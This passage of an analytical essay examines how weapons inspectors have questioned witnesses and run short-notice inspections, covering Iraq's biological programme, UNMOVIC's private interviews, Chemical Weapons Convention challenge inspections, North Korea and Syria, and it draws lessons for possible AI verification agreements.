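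Aziz also said that the inspectors had closed the biological file, then reopened it when they learned about the full purchase in the autumn of 1994. Saddam remarked that this was easier to discover than other things because Iraq had bought the material from the West. Iraqi officials had worked, in Aziz's words, "26 hours in a 24hour period" to erase the evidence at home, but they could not reach a foreign company's sales records.

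This let the interviewers ask about a specific quantity of material. A scientist who could not describe a feed process might just be nervous or badly trained, but if 20 tonnes of growth medium were missing, either somebody had used it or it was still somewhere. Any answer Iraq gave would involve hospitals, stores or deliveries that inspectors could check.

The economic sanctions gave Iraq a reason to answer. Aziz thought the missile, chemical, nuclear and monitoring issues were nearly closed and the biological file was the main obstacle left. Even governments that wanted to trade with Iraq agreed that it had to be resolved. UNSCOM reported, citing the missing medium as evidence, that Iraq had not fully disclosed its programmes, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. Aziz later said that hiding the programme in 1991 and revealing it in July 1995 were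 both his decisions.

Iraq admitted about as much as UNSCOM's evidence indicated, as it did with the IAEA. The missing growth medium pointed to production, so Iraq admitted production but still denied putting any of the agents into weapons.

### What Hussein Kamel added

Hussein Kamel had apparently been at the meeting in May. In the transcript, a Lieutenant General Hussein, the industry minister, complains that whenever Iraq admitted to a small problem, Ekeus came back with another. Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan in August, and Iraq changed its story again. It now admitted that it had made biological weapons but said it had destroyed them in 1991.

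Iraq also led inspectors to the papers at the farm it linked to Kamel's family. These included full versions of nine of the papers Taha had rewritten in 1991, so inspectors could compare the two versions and see what she had chosen to leave out. The inspector David Kelly told Smithson that this showed both the offensive purpose of the research and that the Iraqis had planned what to declare from the very start.

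Kamel's interview with the inspectors does not support crediting him with the whole breakthrough, because Ekeus supplied much of the information on biology. On 22 August Kamel met Ekeus, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich, a Russian member of UNSCOM's staff, in Amman for about three hours. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records the conversation. Ekeus began with a diagram of the programme, and later said that Iraq had put agents into bombs in December 1990. Kamel agreed and added that this had happened at Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons plant. When Ekeus asked about missile warheads, Kamel said there had been very few. Ekeus suggested 25, and Kamel said yes.

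That last answer is weak evidence for the number of warheads, because the figure came from Ekeus and Kamel might have agreed as readily to 20 or 30. Kamel's unprompted remarks are more useful, such as that anthrax had been the main focus, or that Iraq had chosen Al Hakam because it was far from where people lived. He also said that nothing remained of the biological weapons and that they had been destroyed after the inspectors arrived. Moments later he said this had happened before they arrived, and then that it had happened within a month of their arrival.

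Kamel's account of the nuclear work was not entirely reliable either. Iraq had just disclosed the crash programme because it expected Kamel to do so, but when Zifferero raised it with him, Kamel said the story was not true.

By the time Kamel defected, UNSCOM had worked out what Al Hakam was for. It knew that the staff and much of the equipment had come from Salman Pak, an earlier biological weapons site, and Iraq had admitted production. Kamel confirmed this but, according to The Christian Science Monitor, gave the inspectors nothing new on Al Hakam. His defection led the Iraqi government, which was afraid of what he might say, to make the admission about weapons and provide the papers from the farm.

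The inspectors may have encouraged that fear. Newsweek reported in 2003 that they had kept Kamel's account quiet to bluff Iraq into disclosing more. The CIA immediately called the story false, according to Democracy Now!. The bluff would have made sense, since Iraq had to guess how much Kamel had said, but it would also have meant withholding a senior witness's statement that the weapons were gone.

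### The account that never balanced

UNSCOM demolished Al Hakam in the summer of 1996 but never accepted Iraq's figures for the programme's output. It tested them with a mass balance, a calculation of how much product a factory should have made from the materials it used. NTI's *Iraq Biological Overview* reports that inspectors suspected Iraq had made two to four times as much agent as it declared.

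A mass balance depends heavily on the assumed yield. If many batches failed, Iraq could have used up the growth medium while producing much less anthrax than the calculation suggested. UNSCOM had to rely on Taha and her staff for the number of failed batches, but had little reason to believe them after they had claimed for four years that their plant made chicken feed.

In March 1998 a team of experts convened by UNSCOM reviewed Iraq's declaration with an Iraqi delegation in Vienna. The experts spent six days preparing in New York and gave the Iraqis a written commentary before the meeting, according to United Nations (1998). Advance notice makes it harder for a witness to claim surprise or a poor memory, but it also gives the delegation time to agree on its answers. Iraq stopped cooperating later that year, and the inspectors left without settling the matter.

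The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Taha's group had continued to withhold details of how it got rid of some of its anthrax in 1991, which made it impossible for the UN to accept Iraq's account. The missing details did not concern a surviving stock.

### What a failed explanation proves

UNSCOM's questions about civilian work relied on the assumption that people who really do a job can explain it, which made anyone who could not explain it suspect. A failed explanation proves less if honest staff would often fail too.

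Suppose, using invented numbers, that eight in ten people with a made-up job would stumble over a detailed question about it, compared with one in ten people who really do the job. Fakes are then eight times as likely to stumble as genuine workers. If the conditions of the interview make four in ten genuine workers stumble, fakes are only twice as likely to do so, and an inspector should be much more cautious.

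Fear was the most obvious innocent reason for poor answers in Iraq. Tucker says that scientists knew they could be killed for saying too much. They also had reason to fear failure. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program* records that four of the programme's senior managers went to prison in 1984 for making too little progress. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Taha kept quiet about the dumped anthrax for fear of angering Saddam. Fear explains silence about anthrax better than it explains ignorance of chicken feed, which the government wanted its scientists to talk about. Still, an official's coughing might confuse anyone being interviewed. One way to check is to ask staff at a brewery or vaccine plant equally detailed questions with the same sort of minder in the room. If they can answer and the Al Hakam staff cannot, the minder is probably not the reason.

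Narrow assignments are another innocent reason people may be unable to answer an inspector's questions. Someone who cleans fermenters may not know what grows in them, and a researcher who delegates experiments to AI agents may be in a similar position. An inspector can allow for this by asking people only about the work they say they do themselves. The evidence from Al Hakam was fairly good by that standard, because the scientists had trouble explaining their own jobs, not just the factory's purpose.

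Poor memory is a reasonable excuse for forgetting events from several years ago, though a weak one for forgetting this month's work. Kamel, whom Zifferero complimented on his legendary memory, could not remember the name of Taha's former boss until Smidovich suggested it. When Ekeus asked about mycotoxins, the group of mould poisons that includes aflatoxin, Kamel said he did not remember medical terms. He had no obvious reason to hide a name, and he was much more specific about missile engines and gyroscopes. He had overseen the weapons programmes as a manager, so an inspector would have been wrong to hold every gap against him as if he were a microbiologist.

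Incompetence is harder to rule out. A poor factory in a country under sanctions might well make bad pesticide and keep bad accounts. One response, based on Aziz's own reasoning, is to look at what else the same people have done. The team at Al Hakam had run a weapons programme, so basic arithmetic mistakes were hard to blame on lack of ability. But the inspectors could argue this only once they knew about the team's earlier work.

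A good explanation does not clear anyone, either. If a cover business really operates, its staff can memorise a true account of the work, or even live by it, and they will answer most detailed questions correctly. Iraq might have kept its secret for longer if Al Hakam had been better at producing chicken feed. Some of the programme's staff could have learned the civilian process properly, because the programme had taken over a single-cell protein plant at Al Taji in the 1980s, according to United Nations (2005).

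Inspectors can know that a story is false without knowing what it hides. They were right that Al Hakam's staff were lying, and many inspectors took the lies as a sign that Iraq still had a biological weapons programme. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had kept research facilities it could easily have returned to weapons work, but it found no indication that anyone had researched biological agents for weapons after 1991.

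## Iraq in 2002 and 2003: private interviews and misread silence

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, after four years away, with stronger rights to question people. They came from UNMOVIC, headed by Hans Blix, and the IAEA, headed by Mohamed ElBaradei. Both had to pull out on 18 March 2003, the day before the American-led invasion began. In those sixteen weeks, UNMOVIC asked 54 Iraqis for private interviews and held 14. Rihab Taha and her colleagues knew what had happened to some of the anthrax that Iraq could not account for, but they never told the inspectors.

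### The interview clause

Inspectors had been entitled to hold interviews since an exchange of letters with Iraq in May 1991, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), but in practice minders usually sat in. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)* let the inspectors alone decide whether an Iraqi official attended. It required Iraq to provide immediate and private access to anyone whom UNMOVIC or the IAEA wished to interview, in whatever way and place the inspectors chose. The inspectors could also hold interviews outside Iraq and help witnesses and their families to travel.

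The resolution also entitled inspectors to the names of everyone who had ever worked on the weapons programmes. Without such a list, inspectors may be able to interview only the people a government offers them, as happened to the IAEA with the Iraqi "spokespersons" of the early 1990s. UNMOVIC asked for names in December. Its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) records that Iraq's first answer left out people Iraq had named in earlier declarations.

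All these duties fell on the Iraqi government. It could deliver a scientist to the interview and let the scientist refuse to talk. The resolution prohibited Iraq from threatening UN staff, but did not similarly protect the Iraqis they questioned.

### Witnesses who wanted a witness

Early in 2003, UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* reported that UNMOVIC had asked for 13 private interviews and held none. UNMOVIC invited people to a hotel in Baghdad, but they typically arrived with a companion and insisted that the companion stay, so UNMOVIC called the interviews off.

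The IAEA was more flexible. In late January its inspectors flew by helicopter to a site in northern Iraq to interview someone in private. When the person declined to speak privately, they held the interview in the presence of an official from the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors (IAEA, 2003).

The IAEA got answers, but only those that witnesses were willing to give in front of a minder. UNMOVIC avoided tainted testimony but often got none. The difference in approach may partly reflect what each agency needed to know. A minder's presence matters little when inspectors can check an answer about centrifuges against a supplier's records. UNMOVIC was trying to confirm that Iraq had destroyed weapons in 1991, and Iraq had not kept proper records of the destruction, so UNMOVIC would have had to rely much more on the witness's word.

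Keeping the minder out did not always help. In mid-February a senior scientist came to the appointment alone and still refused to speak on UNMOVIC's terms, according to another joint statement from the IAEA (2003). The government may have ordered him to refuse, but an honest scientist might also have wanted a minder present. If inspectors later raided a hidden store, officials would wonder who had tipped them off, and someone who had spent four hours alone with the inspectors could not prove he had kept quiet without a minder to vouch for him.

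ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that witnesses had at first insisted on taping their private interviews and keeping the tapes. For the inspectors, this was hardly better than having a minder present, because officials could demand to hear the tapes.

On 20 January Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. Three people who had refused agreed shortly before Blix and ElBaradei returned to Baghdad on 8 February. By the end of February, UNMOVIC had asked 28 people for private interviews. The report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry notes that by March, Blix thought Iraq was encouraging witnesses not to ask for minders or tape recorders.

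The timing suggests that the government strongly influenced who accepted. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) takes the final count from UNMOVIC's last report on the inspections. That count is a poor measure of how freely Iraqi scientists could speak, because a scientist who agrees to a private interview on his government's orders may be just as frightened as one who refuses.

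The interviews that did take place were substantial. In one set of three interviews, UNMOVIC questioned a senior scientist for about four hours and a missile expert for two and a half, while the IAEA questioned a chemical engineer for two and a half hours (UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward*). The count of 14 excludes inspectors' conversations with staff during ordinary site visits.

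### Taking witnesses abroad

Inspectors hoped that scientists would speak more freely outside Iraq. In January 2003 Iraq effectively ruled out interviews abroad, according to *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put*, a short Military.com item citing the Washington Post. At the end of February UNMOVIC was still working out the practical arrangements for such interviews.

Even with Iraq's consent, the plan had difficulties. The resolution allowed family members to travel but did not define who counted as family, so a scientist might leave with a spouse and children while parents and siblings stayed within the government's reach. Anyone who said something damaging could probably not go home. Agreeing to an interview was therefore close to agreeing to exile, and the resolution did not say which country would take the family in. A scientist hoping for asylum may also exaggerate what he knows, particularly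 if the host government already believes that the weapons exist.

### The anthrax near the palace

Iraq said it had made about 8,300 litres of anthrax before the 1991 war and destroyed all of it at Al Hakam that summer. UN specialists confirmed that Iraq had dumped anthrax there, but they also found signs that it had made about 6,800 litres more. In early 2003 Blix put the discrepancy high on his list of unresolved issues. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, emphasized anthrax when he argued for war at the Security Council in February.

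After the invasion, Taha gave American interrogators an account that could explain at least part of the gap. She said that in April 1991 her staff took anthrax from Al Hakam and stored it in a bungalow near one of Saddam's palaces, at Radwaniyah, about 20 miles west of Baghdad. Later that year they treated it with chemicals to deactivate it and dumped it nearby, on land surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks. Rod Barton, an Australian microbiologist who took part in the questioning, dated the dumping to July, when Iraq ordered the immediate destruction of all its biological agents, The Washington Times reported.

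When Iraq admitted to its biological weapons in 1995, the people involved decided not to disclose this episode. According to *Bulk BW Agents*, an annex to the Iraq Survey Group's final report, they later said the main reason was that they were afraid to tell the regime they had dumped anthrax within sight of a presidential palace. Later declarations repeated the omission. UNMOVIC found that the biological part of Iraq's December 2002 declaration was essentially a rearranged version of the 1997 one.

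The Iraq Survey Group could not establish how far up the hierarchy the secret went. The evidence suggested that Ahmad Murtada, who had answered to Hussein Kamel for the biological programme, knew the secret, though he denied this. The group could not tell whether Amir al-Saadi and Husam Amin, two of the officials who dealt with the inspectors, knew. If they did not, they could not have given the inspectors a true account, however much they wanted to. In early 2003 Iraq set up a commission under General Amir Rashid, Taha's husband, to look for documents about the banned weapons, with powers to search private houses.

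The minders may have posed an unusual problem because Taha's group was apparently keeping a secret from the government, and would especially not have wanted an official to hear it.

A private interview would have removed that official, but Taha would still have had to worry about the follow-up. To check her story, inspectors would have had to take samples beside the palace. Iraqi officials would have asked why the inspectors had chosen that spot, and only a few people could have told the inspectors about it.

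Honesty also carried a diplomatic risk. Under resolution 1441, false statements or omissions in Iraq's new declaration, combined with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further "material breach", and the Council had warned of serious consequences. By telling the truth in early 2003, Taha would have revealed that Iraq had made more anthrax than it had declared a few weeks earlier. Governments that wanted a war could have used this as proof that Iraq was still lying.

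The Washington Times wrote that Taha's account appeared to solve the anthrax mystery, but the Iraq Survey Group was more cautious. It thought it very unlikely that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until 2003, but had no evidence that Iraq had destroyed it all. It relied largely on testimony, and other witnesses described other disposal sites. One scientist said that Iraq had destroyed three tons of anthrax at Al Aziziyah. Another Iraqi said that one of Taha's assistants had told UN inspectors in 1997 about emptying tanks of it into the desert north of Baghdad. The group could not combine these accounts into a total.

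Physical evidence might have supported Taha's story without establishing how much agent was destroyed. In February 2003 UNMOVIC and Iraq were still discussing whether laboratory methods could show how much had been poured away twelve years earlier. Bombs were easier to count. Iraq claimed to have destroyed 157 aerial bombs built for biological agents, and excavations by UNSCOM and later ones in 2003 accounted for 128. Liquid from two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax.

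Iraq also began handing over lists of people who had taken part in the destruction of 1991, including some who had destroyed anthrax. The inspectors left before they could interview those people. In June Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC had questioned only a handful of those on the lists (*Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, 2003).

### The cheater's dilemma

Taha's silence is one example of a wider problem that the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020). She argues that if Iraq admitted more about its past weapons, it would confirm that its earlier statements were false and make other governments less willing to lift the sanctions, but if it admitted nothing, the sanctions would stay. Iraq's leaders also struggled to get their own officials to carry out their decisions.

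Braut-Hegghammer set out much of the evidence in a 2023 lecture, *Cheaters Dilemma*, drawing on captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors. In 1991 Iraq's weapons scientists advised Hussein Kamel to declare everything, because the inspectors were bound to find such large programmes. He decided to admit only what he thought foreigners already knew. Iraq also secretly destroyed weapons that year, which made even a full confession hard to verify. After his capture, Saddam told American interrogators that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake.

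In July 1995, Iraq admitted producing biological agents but not weapons, as a compromise between two officials. Tariq Aziz wanted to admit everything. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons among the chemical ones in its declarations, so admitting to them would reopen the chemical file too. The compromise was meant to protect the earlier declarations, but few people could believe it, since a country has little reason to make large amounts of anthrax and leave it in tanks.

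In August 1995 Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors, yet some officials kept acting as if they had something to hide. Some kept documents at home, including Mahdi Obeidi, who kept his in the garden. In early 2003 the head of the National Monitoring Directorate spent hours pleading with his staff to cooperate, and only some of them did. Braut-Hegghammer also found that senior officials doubted Saddam when he told them Iraq had no weapons, while Saddam and his ministers kept asking for confirmation that nobody was running a secret programme.

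Some of Iraq's attempts to look innocent made it look more suspicious. Officials received orders to admit inspectors even when no minder was available, and never to mention nerve gas in their communications. Braut-Hegghammer interprets the order about nerve gas as an attempt to avoid giving anyone an excuse for an accusation, but foreign governments took it as a sign that Iraq was removing evidence. For much the same reason, Iraqi officials left some historical details from earlier declarations out of the December 2002 version, which made it look less complete.

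Her best evidence may be officials' objections to a proposal that was never carried out. In early 2002 the Iraqi government considered publishing its old weapons declarations in the newspapers to answer American and British allegations. Officials objected that this would expose former suppliers, reveal details of Iraq's missiles and break non-proliferation treaties. In thousands of pages of correspondence, she found nobody objecting that it would expose a current programme. These officials were writing to one another, so they had less reason to pretend than they would have had with inspectors.

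*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter in Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), puts more weight on the sanctions, arguing that the main obstacle to openness was Iraq's doubt that the United States would ever let them end. The two explanations overlap, but they suggest different remedies. A credible promise to lift sanctions would have given Saddam a reason to cooperate, but it would not have made Taha less afraid of him.

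Other governments had reason to be suspicious. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended. Iraq was also breaking the rules on missiles in 2003. Its own declaration included test data showing that the Al Samoud 2 had flown beyond the 150-kilometre limit. UNMOVIC consulted outside experts and then ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles.

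### How much silence could reveal

In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was resisting inspections more to keep its future options open than to hide past misdeeds. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this was reasonable at the time, since inspectors had just caught Iraq moving nuclear equipment on trucks, but she objects that nobody seriously reconsidered it as the evidence changed. Once analysts expected Iraq to hide weapons, a scientist's refusal to talk seemed to fit that expectation.

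But a refusal, like a failed explanation at Al Hakam, proves little when innocent witnesses have strong reasons to do the same. Taha's case was even more misleading because her group was concealing something. An inspector who sensed this would still have been wrong to infer that Iraq had kept the anthrax.

Blix told the Council in June that it would be wrong to assume that something existed "just because it is unaccounted for". He also said that other countries could not be confident that Iraq had disarmed unless it produced the missing items or convincing evidence that they were gone. The two statements are consistent because an unexplained gap is a reason to keep inspecting. With more time, UNMOVIC might have worked through the lists of people who had destroyed the weapons. But Blix warned that Saddam's regime cast doubt on every interview, which would have applied to reassuring answers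 as much as to refusals.

In its later review, UNMOVIC traced much of the problem to Iraq's early lies, which had made inspectors so suspicious of everything that followed, including interviews, that it was almost impossible for Iraq to produce convincing evidence. UNMOVIC wrote, "Proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections." It contrasted Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which had admitted to past weapons programmes and invited inspectors in. The inspectors accepted both countries' declarations.

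The review also describes practical limits on what the inspectors could learn. UNMOVIC averaged more than six inspections a day and had to follow up intelligence tips while preparing reports for the Council. Few people anywhere had hands-on experience producing biological or chemical weapons, and UNMOVIC struggled to find interpreters who understood both the technology and the local Iraqi jargon. Under UNSCOM, new inspectors often had to spend time learning who the Iraqi scientists were and what they had already said.

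More skilled interviewers might have learned more from the 14 people who agreed to talk, but a safe way to correct an old lie mattered most. Taha's group knew what they had made and where they had put it. An agreement on AI could protect witnesses who come forward and give governments a fixed period to correct past declarations without penalty. A government still cheating might use that period to admit only what it expected inspectors to find, as Iraq did for years, so inspectors would have to check the corrections as carefully as the original declarations.

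## Short-notice inspections in chemical, nuclear and biological arms control

The Security Council imposed its inspections on Iraq after a war. Governments that join a treaty voluntarily want more protection for their secrets and have accepted surprise visits only within limits. The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, in force since 1997, sets out these limits in unusual detail. It bans the development, production, storage and use of chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that members comply.

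### From notice to entry

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The request goes to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

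The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the timetable. The OPCW must tell the accused country which site the inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they land. If it gives only the minimum notice, these are the deadlines for an undeclared site:

| Hours after notice | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | The inspectors arrive in the country |
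| 24 | The inspected country must have started recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 | The inspectors must have reached the site's perimeter, where they begin watching the exits |
| 120 | The inspectors must have access to the site |

Much of the delay gives the two countries time to negotiate the perimeter. The accusing country draws a line around the site, and the inspected country may propose a wider one. If they cannot agree, the inspectors may have to negotiate outside for 72 hours. For most declared sites, the inspected country must let them in within 39 hours of the notice.

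A violator could use this time to remove evidence. For the first day, nobody has to record what leaves the site. After that, the inspected country may keep the records itself until the inspectors arrive. The inspectors can then photograph departing traffic and check vehicles, but the rules exempt private cars and people on foot. A tank of nerve agent would be hard to remove this way, but an employee could walk out with a notebook or a hard drive.

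Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they may sample air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide around it before they enter the site.

### Managed access and interviews

Inside the site, the inspectors and the inspected country negotiate what the inspectors may see. This process, called managed access, protects secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products, so that inspectors do not learn a company's recipes. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they pick at random.

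In return, the country must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden has no banned purpose. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. This works fairly well for chemical equipment, which an expert can often recognise from its size and shape, but an inspector would learn very little from glancing at a logged-off computer.

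The Convention also lets inspectors interview anyone who works at the site, but only with representatives of the inspected country present. The representatives may object that a question is irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the inspectors submit it in writing for the country to answer. The inspectors may record any refusal in their report.

In Iraq, resolution 1441 allowed inspectors to interview people without a minder in the room. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected country the right to have a minder present, who can also refer questions meant for a chemist to the government. Interviews under the Convention are therefore best suited to facts that inspectors can check on the spot, such as who works in a building or what a locked store contains.

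### Why nobody has requested one

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, but the OPCW was still reporting on its preparations for one in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but it did not stop Syria from hiding chemical weapons from the OPCW for more than a decade. Governments have also made many accusations. The United States has accused Iran of breaking the Convention, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither asked for an inspection.

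The accusing country takes a considerable risk. It has to explain its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source, and the accused country may have five days to remove evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused country will say the inspection cleared it.

This may help to explain what happened after the United States fired missiles at Syria's Shayrat air base in 2017, saying that Syria had launched a sarin attack from there. The Century Foundation reported that Syria and its allies then spent months calling for the OPCW to visit Shayrat, while the United States showed little interest. By then, an inspection that found nothing would have helped Syria without proving much about the day of the attack.

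Governments can often use a less confrontational procedure, the technical assistance visit. OPCW experts have made three such visits to Ukraine at its request, and samples from the battlefield contained CS, a riot-control agent that the Convention bans as a method of warfare. However, these visits can only reach places that the requesting country controls. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) also draw on the collapse of a missile treaty between the United States and Russia to advise governments to raise suspicions early and in private, because positions tend to harden once a dispute is public.

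The OPCW's staff cannot start a challenge inspection themselves. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), its head said the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan.

Another explanation, which Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari offer in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence*, is that governments do not request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. A patron could not easily block an inspection in the Council, but it could retaliate against the accuser. The record does not show how much this matters, because no government has challenged a country without a patron either. The risk to the accuser explains more of the cases, and a powerful patron adds to that risk.

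Their article came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, where teams analysed a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. (One team counted 33 agreements and another 31.) In agreements between two parties, the parties inspect each other under 95 per cent of the mechanisms. In agreements with more members, 47 per cent of the mechanisms use an international body.

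A second team, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found in *Who Watches* that international bodies run 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. Roughly two in five of the mechanisms run by international bodies are therefore challenge mechanisms, compared with one in twenty of the rest. The team concludes that an inspecting body's credibility matters when relations are hostile. This is plausible, but the numbers are small and describe only what agreements provide for. The Convention's challenge procedure has an international inspectorate but has never been used, so a neutral inspector does not remove the need for a party willing to make an accusation.

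### North Korea's refusal

The IAEA can request an inspection without an accusation from another country. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the agency check all their nuclear material. If a country's information is inadequate, the agency's director general can ask for a special inspection, which may include places the country has not declared. The country still has to agree to let the inspectors in.

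In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in its plant and had the samples analysed. Some of the plutonium in used fuel slowly decays into americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the proportion of americium indicates how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples contained plutonium of several ages, which meant that North Korea had separated it more than once.

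American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites in North Korea that appeared to hold waste from plutonium production. In February 1993 Hans Blix, who then headed the IAEA, requested a special inspection of both, because the waste could have helped show how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea replied that they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear work. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but the IAEA never carried out the special inspection.

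Most armies would object to foreign inspectors at their bases, so North Korea's refusal alone proved little. It was much more suspicious because the samples had already contradicted the country's declaration. But the IAEA could not determine from the samples whether North Korea was hiding a few more grams of plutonium or enough for a bomb, and it had no good way to find out without access to the waste.

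### A remark at Vector

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, so the United States and Britain had to negotiate access to Soviet laboratories. A Soviet defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, had told Britain that Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, was developing biological weapons. In January 1991 a team of twelve American and British specialists visited four of its institutes.

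The Soviet hosts had plenty of time to prepare. In Frontline's interview *Frank Malinoski*, Malinoski, an American member of the team, recalls that Soviet officials had stalled the group in London for two weeks in December. At the institutes, the visitors found rooms without equipment, including an empty cold room two storeys high. When they asked what it had held, they got vague answers. The institutes employed thousands of people, but the visitors met only about ten to thirty of them.

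The visitors nevertheless learned that staff at Vector, an institute in the Siberian town of Koltsovo, were working with smallpox. After smallpox was eradicated, governments had agreed through the World Health Organization to keep the virus in only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Its presence at Vector was therefore a violation, so the visitors did not have to settle whether the research was defensive.

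Later accounts often describe a researcher accidentally revealing the secret. The recollections of people who were there broadly support this, though they are incomplete. Malinoski says only that "we were told" about the smallpox, without identifying the speaker. David Kelly, a British inspector on the team who later worked in Iraq, remembered technical staff admitting to the work and senior officials then contradicting them. The staff may not have known the cover story, or they may have wanted the visitors to know the truth.

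Kelly and Malinoski were on the same side, so they are not fully independent witnesses. Ken Alibek, the senior Biopreparat official who accompanied the team, later moved to the United States and said that the Soviet Union had produced tons of smallpox. His account supports the admission, but also shows that the remark had revealed little of the programme.

The visitors picked up other hints in the corridors, away from the tape recorders. The head of the institute at Obolensk, where plague work took up three floors of one building, told the visitors that they did not know how virulent plague could be. Malinoski thought the hosts were eager to show how far behind the Americans were. A minder can stop a scientist from answering a question, but may not expect the scientist to boast in casual conversation.

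After the visit, the Soviet side demanded to inspect American laboratories. Malinoski considers this a stalling tactic, and says it put the United States on the defensive and helped end the pressure for more disclosure. Any government thinking of requesting a challenge inspection has to expect a similar demand in return.

### Syria before and after December 2024

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Security Council resolution 2118 required Syria to give inspectors immediate access to any site and to anyone the OPCW considered important. These formal rights were stronger than those in a challenge inspection.

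The OPCW verified the destruction of the chemicals and production plants that Syria declared, but it could never confirm that the declaration was complete. Al-Bab (2020) recounts how Syrian officials gave changing and often contradictory explanations when inspectors found signs of sarin. At al-Sayed, an underground site near Homs, officials said they had never finished building a plant to mix sarin and fill weapons with it. But the soil contained traces of sarin's main ingredients, and the inspectors found none of the officials' later explanations scientifically plausible.

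In *Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025), the OPCW's director-general described 11 years of obstruction before rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. Inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March 2025 with the new government's help. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme.

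In August 2025, weapons experts who had served Assad told the inspectors of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW thought these might count as chemical weapons and asked the Syrian authorities not to move them, but poor security delayed the inspectors' visit. When they arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The OPCW team saw parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders.

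The experts had apparently told the truth, but the five-month delay deprived the inspectors of most of the physical evidence. Someone may have wanted to hide the cylinders, or may have wanted the scrap metal. At the same base, the inspectors found 14 large, empty storage containers and took eight samples from them.

Residues and documents have lasted longer. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes decaying barrels buried at another site. Samples from August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products, and samples from January 2026 contained a second agent. The Syrian authorities have also handed over 37 boxes of documents.

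In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. In August the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

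It is hard to say how much of this came from the interviews, because the OPCW bases its view that Syria may have to declare at least four of the visited sites on interviews, samples and documents together. The cylinders are the clearest case in which witnesses told inspectors what to look for.

The change of government made it safer for the experts to reveal where the old government had kept its weapons. They may still be reluctant to say who ordered the use of those weapons, because the OPCW shares information with a UN body that helps prosecute war crimes in Syria. A witness who describes an order may also have to explain his own part in carrying it out.

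Even with a cooperative government, the account will probably stay incomplete. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration. The OPCW was also missing a quarter of its annual budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its share, and might have to pause destruction work in Syria, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

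### What short notice can catch

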